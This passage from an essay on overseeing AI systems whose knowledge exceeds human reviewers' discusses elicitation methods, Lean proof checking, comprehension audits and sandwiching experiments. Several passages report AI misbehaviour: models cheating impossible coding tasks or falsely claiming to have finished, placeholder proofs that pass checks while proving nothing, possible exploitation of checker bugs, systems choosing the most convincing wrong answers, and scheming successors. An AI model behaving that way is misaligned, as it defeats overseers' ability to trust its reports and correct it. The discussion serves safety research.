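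Some of the success may also come from easy tests. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods came close to ICM on the same tasks. One method had the model label some examples, then label them again with the first labels in its prompt. On the blog posts, their model scored about 75% with no examples and about 78% with correctly labeled ones, so there was little hidden ability to bring out. With over ten times as many training examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten percentage points on two tasks, while the simple methods mostly stopped improving or collapsed.

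They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In their attempt on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the run ended. An overseer without an answer key wouldn't have known to stop at the peak. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, because these techniques may fail where people consistently hold a false belief that the model represents prominently.

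Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder tests based on this worry. In one, a model had to choose between two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. In another, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness, even though the prompt asked about facts.

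They also tested the obvious method from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones. The easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger, and the hard task was spotting malicious computer commands. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an eight-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, it beat every unsupervised method when nearly all the unlabelled examples were harmless. Training on easy questions can carry over surprisingly far, but an overseer could not have told in advance which model it would work for.

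When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Combining several methods sometimes helped, but not reliably. The researchers did not test ICM itself, methods that retrain the whole model, or weak-to-strong generalization, any of which might do better. Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised methods are most useful where nobody has the correct answers, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused a disaster.

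## Checking results without acquiring the knowledge

An overseer who can confirm a system's answer has less need to draw out the knowledge behind it. The purest case is the *zero-knowledge proof* in cryptography, which convinces somebody that a claim is true without teaching them anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s as a special kind of interactive proof.

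Suppose Victor can't tell red from green. Peggy gives him two balls that look the same to him and says that one is red and the other green. Victor puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and holds them out again. Peggy then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

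After 20 correct answers, Victor has very good evidence that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red. He knew each time whether he had swapped them, so he learned nothing new about the swaps from Peggy's answers. He could have written a realistic transcript of the whole exchange without her. Cryptographers call an exchange zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced a convincing record of it alone.

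Victor's gap can't be closed, because no lesson will give him colour vision, but he can still check Peggy's claim. The test works only because he controls it. If Peggy could see his hands in a mirror, she could pass every round with identical balls. The test also confirms slightly less than she claimed, because she would pass with two red balls if one had a scratch. Victor knows that the balls differ in some way Peggy can see, but he has to take her word that the difference is colour.

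### What a proof assistant settles

Mathematics in 2026 provides much larger examples. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking by accepting or rejecting each step.

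The person who runs proof-checking software doesn't need to know what the proof is about. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all the formal proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them".

For the Riemann hypothesis, a whole community did the checking. The day after Levent Alpöge released his proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had answered four questions:

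1. **Is the statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

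*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules of code, but one of the independent checkers took less than 28 minutes to check the full exported proof.

All this means the overseer has to trust the software that checks the proof instead of the proof's author, and that software can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He has not seen an AI agent attempt this unless somebody asked it to. Still, he wrote a checker called con-leche, along with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The communities used it on the Riemann proof. They also ran their checks on an inert copy of the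 proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, a precaution like making sure that Peggy has no mirror.

### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to read the statement to determine whether it means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. One might write it in Lean as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false.

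That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that made a statement trivially true would be worse, because Lean would accept a valid proof of it even though the proof had no bearing on the intended problem.

For some theorems, the statement alone takes a great deal of reading. The company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. An AI wrote the around 5,600 lines of definitions that determine what the theorem's formal statement means. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The post argues that by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. A wrong definition would probably have made the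 theorem false. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case, because people had written and vetted its statement before any proof existed.

Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

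A formal theorem can also assume too much. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that one team then used an automated system to formalise the argument. Lean's libraries lacked the number theory it needed, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks "while proving nothing". Another team completed the formalisation by adding the two deepest results as unproved assumptions in the theorem itself, which is legitimate if readers notice the assumptions. Park concludes that formal verification uses up human mathematical expertise rather than replacing it. This seems right for writing statements and libraries, but much less so for running the checker.

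### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis involves both kinds of judgment. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis held that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, so the number of steps would grow exponentially with *n* whatever the method.

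On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this for every *c*. As Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in its running time grows in proportion to

*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 when *n* = 2¹⁰⁰ and about 0.13 when *n* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

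The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Szeider read the formal statement and reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it correctly expresses the intended result for that weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. He also found, though the paper does not mention it, that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number is more than 39,000 digits long, and no computer could ever store an input that large.

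So the refutation removes the support for many theorems about which problems are hard, but the algorithm doesn't help anyone solve actual 3-SAT problems faster. Lean could confirm the theorem, but it took an expert who could follow the algorithm to work out how little it changes in practice. An official who knew only that a famous hypothesis had been refuted might conclude that scheduling and logistics were about to become easy.

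Anthropic released its own refutation, also formalised in Lean. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the company's paper states that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Lean can check the formal proof, but it can't determine whether it matches the printed one.

### From a checked proof to an understood one

People can check every step of a proof without understanding it, and this was true long before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser asked him to read a handwritten manuscript on what became known as the switching lemma. After many hours, he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the lemma properly only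 years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

The time between checking a proof and understanding it has varied a lot for the AI proofs of 2026. People understood the Exponential Time Hypothesis result quickly. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that favored simplicity over the best bounds, and Fortnow was recommending O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the argument. OpenAI also arranged for three leading experts, including both people who proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study its proof. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), labeled it "Human understanding: some parts".

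Experts took a few weeks to understand OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture says, roughly, that for certain systems of equations it is hard to satisfy even 1% of the equations when 99% could be satisfied together. OpenAI released the proof in October, along with a Lean certificate and other new proofs. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Podcast about the Topic* that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told him that the paper felt like it was written by a person on psychedelics. She then spent nearly all her time on it, working with one of OpenAI's own models and with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. By the end of the month she had given two whiteboard talks on the proof and could name its central idea, a new way of constructing a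 code.

Nobody had this knowledge at the start of October. A few weeks later one person could teach it to others, but it took someone who had worked on the problem for about 17 years. By then, experts had also worked through the quasi-Riemann proof, which Quanta Magazine presented as an exception among recent AI proofs.

Mathematicians have made much less progress in understanding the Riemann hypothesis itself. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas. Interest is high, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne speak.

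The proof is about 60,000 pages long, not more than 250,000 as Alpöge first said. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge admitted three days after the release that the larger figure was a joke. At an hour a page, one person would need 30 years to read the proof instead of 125. Alpöge also said that he made it long on purpose and that most of it was probably unnecessary. If he is right, the proof's length mostly reflects how he produced it and is poor evidence of how hard its ideas are.

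### The medallists' objection

In September 2026, before most of these results, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want. When only people solved problems, somebody nearly always understood the solution, but a company that aims only at the solution can get it without the understanding.

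De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that standard, Alpöge's 17 million lines are not a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the Riemann hypothesis is true whatever one calls the file that establishes it. Tao's recommendation is more practical. McBurnett quotes him as wanting mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding its "right proof".

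An overseer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can largely ignore the objection, but it matters more to one who has to act on the theorem. Szeider's discovery about the 3-SAT algorithm came from understanding how the algorithm works, and further checking in Lean would not have produced it. Understanding also helps people decide what to ask next, and Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who grasped the new ideas could do many new things with them.

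### Results that no software can check

Few of the judgments people want from an AI system can be stated formally. For example, nobody can write "this policy will reduce poverty" in Lean. Park suggests requiring AI systems to state the claims most important to a decision in a form that software can check, but he concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. A valid proof that a bridge will stand on firm soil doesn't show that it will stand if it is built on sand.

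Where no proof is available, an overseer can sometimes test what a system has made. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, had AI systems build a whole mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He knew what people should be able to do with the app, so he tried each of those tasks. The systems also gave reasons for their technical choices, which he could read and question but not verify. This is one person's account of his own project, and he offers it as an illustration. Tests like his can show that an app does what its owner wants in the cases they try, but they can't rule out that it also does something else, such as sending users' data to a stranger.

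The remaining option is to wait and see what happens, which can fail in several ways. The outcome may arrive too late. If a model designs a coating to protect pipes for 50 years, the engineers who approve it will retire before anyone knows whether it worked. The outcome may also be impossible to undo, as with the release of an engineered organism into the wild. Or a system or a person may make a bad outcome look good. A customer-service system judged by the number of complaints can score well by hiding the complaints form, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a thief who fools a camera.

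A plan for controlling a highly capable AI system could have all three problems. It might work for years and fail only once the system had more power, the failure might be irreversible, and the system might be able to falsify the evidence.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

When people can't judge a result, they often judge whoever produced it. In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines a novice who can't assess a question directly and has to choose between two experts who disagree about it. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use. The last column of the table applies them to an AI system.

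| Evidence | How it helps a novice | Difficulty with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert may answer objections better | A model can argue fluently for a wrong answer |
| Agreement from other experts | Several people have reached the same view | Copies of a model share its mistakes |
| Appraisals by people who can judge experts, including credentials | Universities and professional bodies have assessed the expert | Nobody may be qualified to assess it |
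| Interests and biases | A sponsor may have paid for one of the opinions | Training may have rewarded answers that people like |
| Track record | Past answers have turned out right | Only some outcomes are visible |

Goldman distinguishes following an argument from watching how an expert argues. A novice who can't follow the argument may still notice that one expert readily answers every objection while the other keeps avoiding objections. This is weak evidence even when the experts are human, because a practised speaker may also reply quickly. Lumbroso cites experiments in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendation whether or not it was correct. In later work, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to look up or could spot an inconsistency.

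Counting experts can mislead as well. Goldman argues that a thousand followers who believe whatever a guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Suppose a proof has a 50% chance of being correct before review, and a reviewer accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of incorrect ones. If the reviewer accepts the proof, the chance that it is correct rises to 75%. If a second, equally accurate reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's also accepts it, the chance rises to 90%. But if the second reviewer always agrees with the first, it stays at 75%.

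This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's comparison of its Lean proof with the printed paper. According to Novaknown, the reviewers were other instances of the models that wrote the proof. Separate instances won't always agree, so they are better than Goldman's followers, but they probably share blind spots. The people who verified the Riemann proof dealt with the same problem by using checkers that different people had written independently.

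Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's current answer may still be able to judge earlier ones, because a claim that a novice can't check at one time can become checkable later. Assessing an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse at a particular place in a particular year takes expertise beforehand, but anyone there on the day can see whether the eclipse happens. The novice can therefore find out that astronomers are reliable without learning any astronomy, much as Victor found out that Peggy could tell the balls apart.

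Track records help least where mistakes do the most harm. If a system fails 1% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after 300 successes in a row, an overseer can be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below 1%, and a rate just under 1% may be far too high for a decision nobody can reverse. The earlier trials must also resemble the new case. A system that has predicted a thousand eclipses has no record in economic policy, and a system that behaves differently when the stakes are high could have a perfect record on low-stakes trials.

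### Who can recognise good safety research?

Goldman's third kind of evidence depends on someone being able to judge the experts. A novice who can't evaluate AI safety research might rely on specialists, or on an AI system to evaluate it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested the second option by giving models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asking which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

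With only 92 pairs, 60% is just under two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so even the best model may have had little of the skill. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it. AI was settling famous mathematical problems in the same period, so ability at work that software can check evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about other work.

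If people match the experts' labels only about three-quarters of the time, a fair amount of what the test measures is a matter of opinion. The labels record which proposal experts preferred. Researchers can therefore use TASTE to check whether a model shares the experts' preferences, but not whether those preferences are good, because nobody knows which proposals would make AI safer and finding out could take years.

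### Comprehension audits

AI also weakens the indirect signs that people have used to judge one another. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes this problem for university departments hiring theoretical computer scientists. A long list of papers means less when AI can prove theorems and write them up. Candidates may slant their statements about AI use in their own favor, and many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. A group of theory faculty has proposed that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example in a blackboard talk.

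*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a proposal from October 2026, would apply a similar test inside AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The proposal quotes an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". It mainly warns that people may lose track because there is too much AI output to read, long before any of it is beyond an expert's understanding. Most of this gap would be teachable, but nobody has time to close it.

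In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting without help from AI. No one person has to know everything, but somebody on the team must understand each key aspect. If the team fails, it must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would lead to suspended releases and the withdrawal of earlier ones.

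The auditors would examine only a sample. Suppose a team fails to understand 10% of the pieces it works on. Auditing 20 pieces at random would find at least one that the team misunderstood about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the team has misunderstood one piece in 1,000, the same audit has a 2% chance of finding it. Audits can therefore catch a general decline in understanding, but would rarely catch a single act of sabotage. Another expected benefit of the proposal is that people will check more carefully if they know their work might be audited.

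Its argument that approval without comprehension is "meaningless" is too strong as a general claim. People approved the Riemann proof without comprehending it, and their approval meant a great deal because experts had agreed on the statement in advance and trustworthy software checked the proof. But few changes to an AI system have an agreed statement of what they should do, let alone a proof that they do it. Without these, the only check may be a person who understands the change.

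To pass the audits, teams would need to thoroughly understand a contribution's design, how its code behaves and how they carried out the work, and be familiar with its main findings. They would have to explain a model's internal workings and behaviour only as far as the industry already understands them. A stricter rule would stop nearly all AI development, since nobody could pass. Under the proposed rule, however, a team could pass an audit on a model whose most important behaviour no human can explain.

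## Whether the difference breaks the analogy

The experts in a sandwiching experiment take no part in the oversight, but the fact that they exist may still make the novices' job easier, in ways that would not carry over to a superhuman system. In six steps, the argument against the analogy is:

1. If an expert knows the answer, people can state it in human concepts.
2. If an expert knows the answer, at least one person was able to reach it.
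3. If experts know the answer, they have probably written about the subject, so a model trained on human text has seen traces of their knowledge.
4. An oversight method may bridge the gap between novices and a model only because one or more of these things is true.
5. When a model knows something superhuman, it may be that none of them is true.
6. So a method that succeeds in a sandwiching experiment may fail on a superhuman system.

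Steps 1 and 2 are close to true by definition. An expert who can't explain an answer can still give it, as chick sexers did when they said "male" or "female". Step 3 is only usually true, since a mechanic who has spent 20 years on one factory's machines may have written nothing down. Where step 3 holds, the model may already have the concept the overseers want to bring out. Burns and colleagues call this worry pretraining leakage.

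Step 5 is easy to accept because it is only a claim about what may happen. In known cases, at least one of the three conditions tends to hold. No model could have read a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had one, but people had stated the hypothesis in their own concepts, and that was enough for Lean to check a proof of it. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet grandmasters still seem to have learned from it. It's hard to give an example where all three conditions fail, but that doesn't mean such cases are rare, since part of the difficulty is that anyone who described one clearly would be using human concepts.

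The argument depends mostly on step 4, a claim about methods that can be true of some and not others. Quoting a story to a judge works only if somebody wrote the answer into the story. A proof checker works on any statement that people can formalise, whether or not a person could have found the proof. Training on weak labels works only if the model already has the right concept, and nobody knows how often models form such concepts without human text to learn them from.

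The conclusion takes away a reason for confidence without giving a reason to expect failure.

### Why Cotra left out AlphaGo Zero

Cotra made part of this distinction herself. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as superhuman in an extremely strong sense. It beats the best players, and they probably couldn't reliably recognise some of its moves as good. She set it aside because a computer can tell who won a game, and training on wins and losses is enough to bring out the program's full strength, so nobody has to judge the moves.

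One reader replied that a Go program is the truly superhuman case because it outplays everyone at Go, its only skill, whereas GPT-3 arguably had more knowledge than the average person about almost anything people write about but wasn't better than the best people at any of it. The reader also thought this explained the exclusion, since a Go program has no hidden knowledge that it fails to use and that an overseer could draw out.

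Cotra and the reader were interested in different properties, and a task can have either one without the other:

| | Some people have the knowledge | Nobody has it |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can score the result** | Long division | Go at AlphaGo Zero's level, new formal proofs |
| **No program can score the result** | Medical advice, translation | Whether a new plan for controlling a stronger AI will work |

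Sandwiching experiments study subjects like medical advice, where experts can score the result but no program can. In the chess and Go studies, no human has the knowledge, but a program can score the result. Oversight of superhuman systems matters most where neither experts nor programs can score the result.

Success with each difficulty separately is only weak evidence that people can handle both together, because they deal with one by relying on the absence of the other. A Go professional who doubts a machine's idea can play it out and see who wins. A patient who can't judge medical advice can ask a doctor. Someone assessing a new plan for controlling a stronger AI can neither try it out to see whether it works nor ask an expert who knows.

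Cotra suggested a way to connect them, using her proposed tools for looking inside a model. Researchers could try the tools on AlphaGo Zero, with professional Go players, before using them on a stock-picking model. The AlphaZero study later did something close to the first step, with chess. Stock-picking is still a fairly easy test, since researchers can eventually check the picks against market results.

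### What else changes besides knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal while both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a perfect score solves only part of the problem, because it determines what training rewards but not what goals a system acquires while learning to get the reward. Cotra revised her passage on AlphaGo Zero to say so.

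He mainly objected to the idea that tools that work just below the level of the best humans should keep working just above it. He asked which other conditions had stayed the same during the experiments. The AI may have been too weak to model human psychology in detail, or may have searched only lightly for answers that people would approve of. The test situations may also have been like those in training, which might not be true once a powerful system had started to change the world. He wanted researchers to list such conditions whenever they reported a success.

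The second of these can defeat an overseer even if the gap in knowledge stays the same. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 is convincing enough to fool a particular reviewer. A system that gives a wrong answer at random will almost never fool them, but one that generates 100,000 wrong answers and submits the most convincing will almost certainly succeed. An experiment with the first system would make the reviewer look reliable.

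Yudkowsky still saw a use for sandwiching. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether they succeeded. This is a fair test only while the system is too weak to fool the second group, and only if the researchers don't keep retrying until something passes.

Both MIRI researchers put more hope in understanding what a model is thinking. Cotra doubted that the usual tools for this would scale to cases where people don't understand the model's concepts, so this approach may run into the same obstacle as sandwiching. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, is more optimistic. It argues that a more capable model will get better at behaving well when tested, but won't clearly get better at hiding the relevant thoughts from tools that inspect its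 internals. That may be right about thoughts people can recognise, such as "this is a test", but it is less reassuring about thoughts for which people have no concept.

### Most oversight may fail on cost

A different reply is that the argument is about the wrong cases. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that oversight methods will mainly be used for actions people could understand if they spent long enough on them, but that there will be too many actions and each will take too long.

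Suppose AI agents submit 10,000 code changes a week to a company with 50 reviewers who each work 40 hours. The reviewers have an average of 12 minutes per change. If a reviewer needs two working days to understand a change properly, together they can understand 125 a week. Nearly 99% of the changes go through without anyone understanding them, even though the reviewers have no gap in ability.

Shlegeris requires only that the reviewer can tell how good the proposed solution is, not that they know the best possible one. He compares the situation to researchers looking for ways around a model's safeguards. They can find them, but each attempt takes so long that they can't quickly test every new version of the model. Delay can also be a problem if agents have to wait for somebody to approve their next action.

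He concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. If overseeing one action would cost more than the whole project's budget, it doesn't matter whether people could have understood it with unlimited money. But he thinks much of the danger will come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape notice if the entire budget went into examining it, but very plausible that it would escape a routine check.

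How much a developer can spend on each human judgment depends partly on how efficiently models learn. With $1 million, a developer could buy 100,000 judgments at $10 each or 1,000 at $1,000 each. If more capable models can learn from fewer examples, buying fewer, more expensive judgments may become the better option, and expensive human attention would be more useful than people now assume.

This is a strong argument, and it makes some of the most ordinary experiments more relevant. In the QuALITY trial by Bowman and colleagues, participants lacked only time, which is the kind of gap Shlegeris expects. But they needed only three to six times longer to read the story properly, while the code reviewers would need 80 times longer. Participants could also search for a phrase the model had quoted, which wouldn't help the code reviewers find a missing security check.

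*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no literature on how to scale human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated research produces.

Two essays from inside Anthropic support the claim that the effort of review has been the main obstacle so far. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, reports that transcripts of models' work had grown so long that reviewers wanted AI help, but that nothing in them was fundamentally beyond people. *Alignment is not solved*, written soon afterwards, describes developers as still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what models produced. Both essays predate the AI proofs of late 2026. The Riemann proof is an ambiguous counterexample, because its length alone would stop most readers.

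One of the researchers behind doubly-efficient debate agreed with Shlegeris that cost is important, but said other difficulties come back with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find.

### Questions that no single person can answer

Some tasks look superhuman only because no one person knows all the subjects involved. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that specialists can often rule out an answer even when they can't say which one is right. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't the heart.

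These partial judgments can be enough to estimate how accurate a model is. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, each equally likely to be ruled out. When the model gets a question wrong, there is then a one-in-three chance that it picked the ruled-out answer. If it picks the ruled-out answer on 10% of all questions, it must be wrong on about 30% of them, so people can estimate its accuracy at about 70% without knowing the correct answer to any question.

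The method still relies on human knowledge, split among people who each have part of it. Somebody also has to put the right answer on the list. If the true diagnosis is a disease nobody has identified, the specialists could correctly rule out every diagnosis on the list, and the model would still have no correct answer to choose. So the method can extend oversight far beyond any one expert, but not to answers that people can't yet state.

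### The business owner and the lawyer

People may fail to bridge a gap well even when they could. Replying to Cotra's proposal, John Wentworth compared sandwiching to a business owner working with a lawyer on a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what they want but doesn't know the law. The lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The lawyer stands for the model, and the expert is an owner who also knows contract law. Sandwiching succeeds if the ordinary owner and the lawyer together produce a contract as good as the expert owner's.

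Wentworth thinks people are still bad at using the help of experts in subjects they don't know, despite centuries of practice. At technology companies, he had seen a product designer who could write code do far better than a designer and an engineer working together. Even a well-meaning mortgage adviser probably won't find a customer as good a mortgage as the customer would find with the adviser's expertise. He thought there was an 80% chance that solving sandwiching in a way that works across subjects would require a major new idea.

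His examples are anecdotes, but they are some evidence against assuming that the teachable case is easy. They also suggest that a failed sandwiching experiment may be more informative than a successful one. If a method can't get novices to reproduce what experts already know, there is less reason to trust it on questions nobody can answer.

AI might make it more worthwhile to close a teachable gap, though. A business owner could study contract law for a year, but a slightly better contract wouldn't justify the time. A model can answer the owner's questions all night, which few clients could afford to have a lawyer do. Another participant in the discussion noted that amplification aims to provide the benefits of a year's study without requiring the study. Cotra replied that researchers had put so little effort into the problem that nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard.

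Another reader argued that in some subjects an overseer can recognise success without being able to produce it. For example, a model would struggle to invent a room-temperature superconductor that impressed physicists but didn't work. The reader was more worried about biology, and more worried still about social questions. People can test a superconductor in a laboratory, so the example fits Cotra's reason for leaving out Go.

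On moral questions, it isn't clear who the experts are. If ordinary people disagree with a panel of ethicists, neither group is necessarily wrong, so it may not be an achievement for ordinary people to train a model that agrees with the ethicists. Wentworth thought this mattered less than it seemed, because most of what people want from an AI is uncontroversial, such as not flooding a room to fill a cauldron.

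### One small step at a time

People may never have to oversee a vastly superhuman system. A reader's reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that if one generation of AI is aligned, it can monitor and help align a next generation that is only slightly smarter. The reply adds that the new system will be less capable than the old one for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early. *Alignment is not solved* similarly argues that people only have to align a system about as good as they are at alignment research. They can read that system's work because it is in their own field, and the system can then work on aligning its successors.

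If each AI system oversees the next, a later system may know things no human knows, but its overseer would nearly know them too. Sandwiching would then be a reasonable model of the first step, where people oversee a system near their own level. People would never have to directly oversee a system far beyond that level.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if no system tries to sabotage it. At each step, people and AI systems estimate the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new system, which then helps to assess its own successor. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Here, a mistake could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovered the error.

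Mistakes in AI-written research will probably be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. AI systems also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one system may make the same mistakes, and eventually there may be safety arguments that no human can follow.

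Some errors are already common. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Researchers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. An overseer who doesn't know whether a task is possible would find the same behaviour much harder to detect.

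Even small risks add up. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of going well, all ten will go well about 60% of the time. The steps may not get easier to check, either. *Alignment is not solved* reports little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear criteria for success. It tentatively suggests that this is because the tasks of this kind with correct labels don't benefit much from reasoning. If so, by choosing tasks with known answers, researchers ended up with tasks unlike the ones they cared about.

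### Treating the gap as one number

To say that one system is "slightly" ahead of another assumes a scale on which to measure them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. If the stronger system's rating in the game is *d* points higher, the chance that oversight succeeds is

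*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10ˣ), where *x* = *d* ÷ 400

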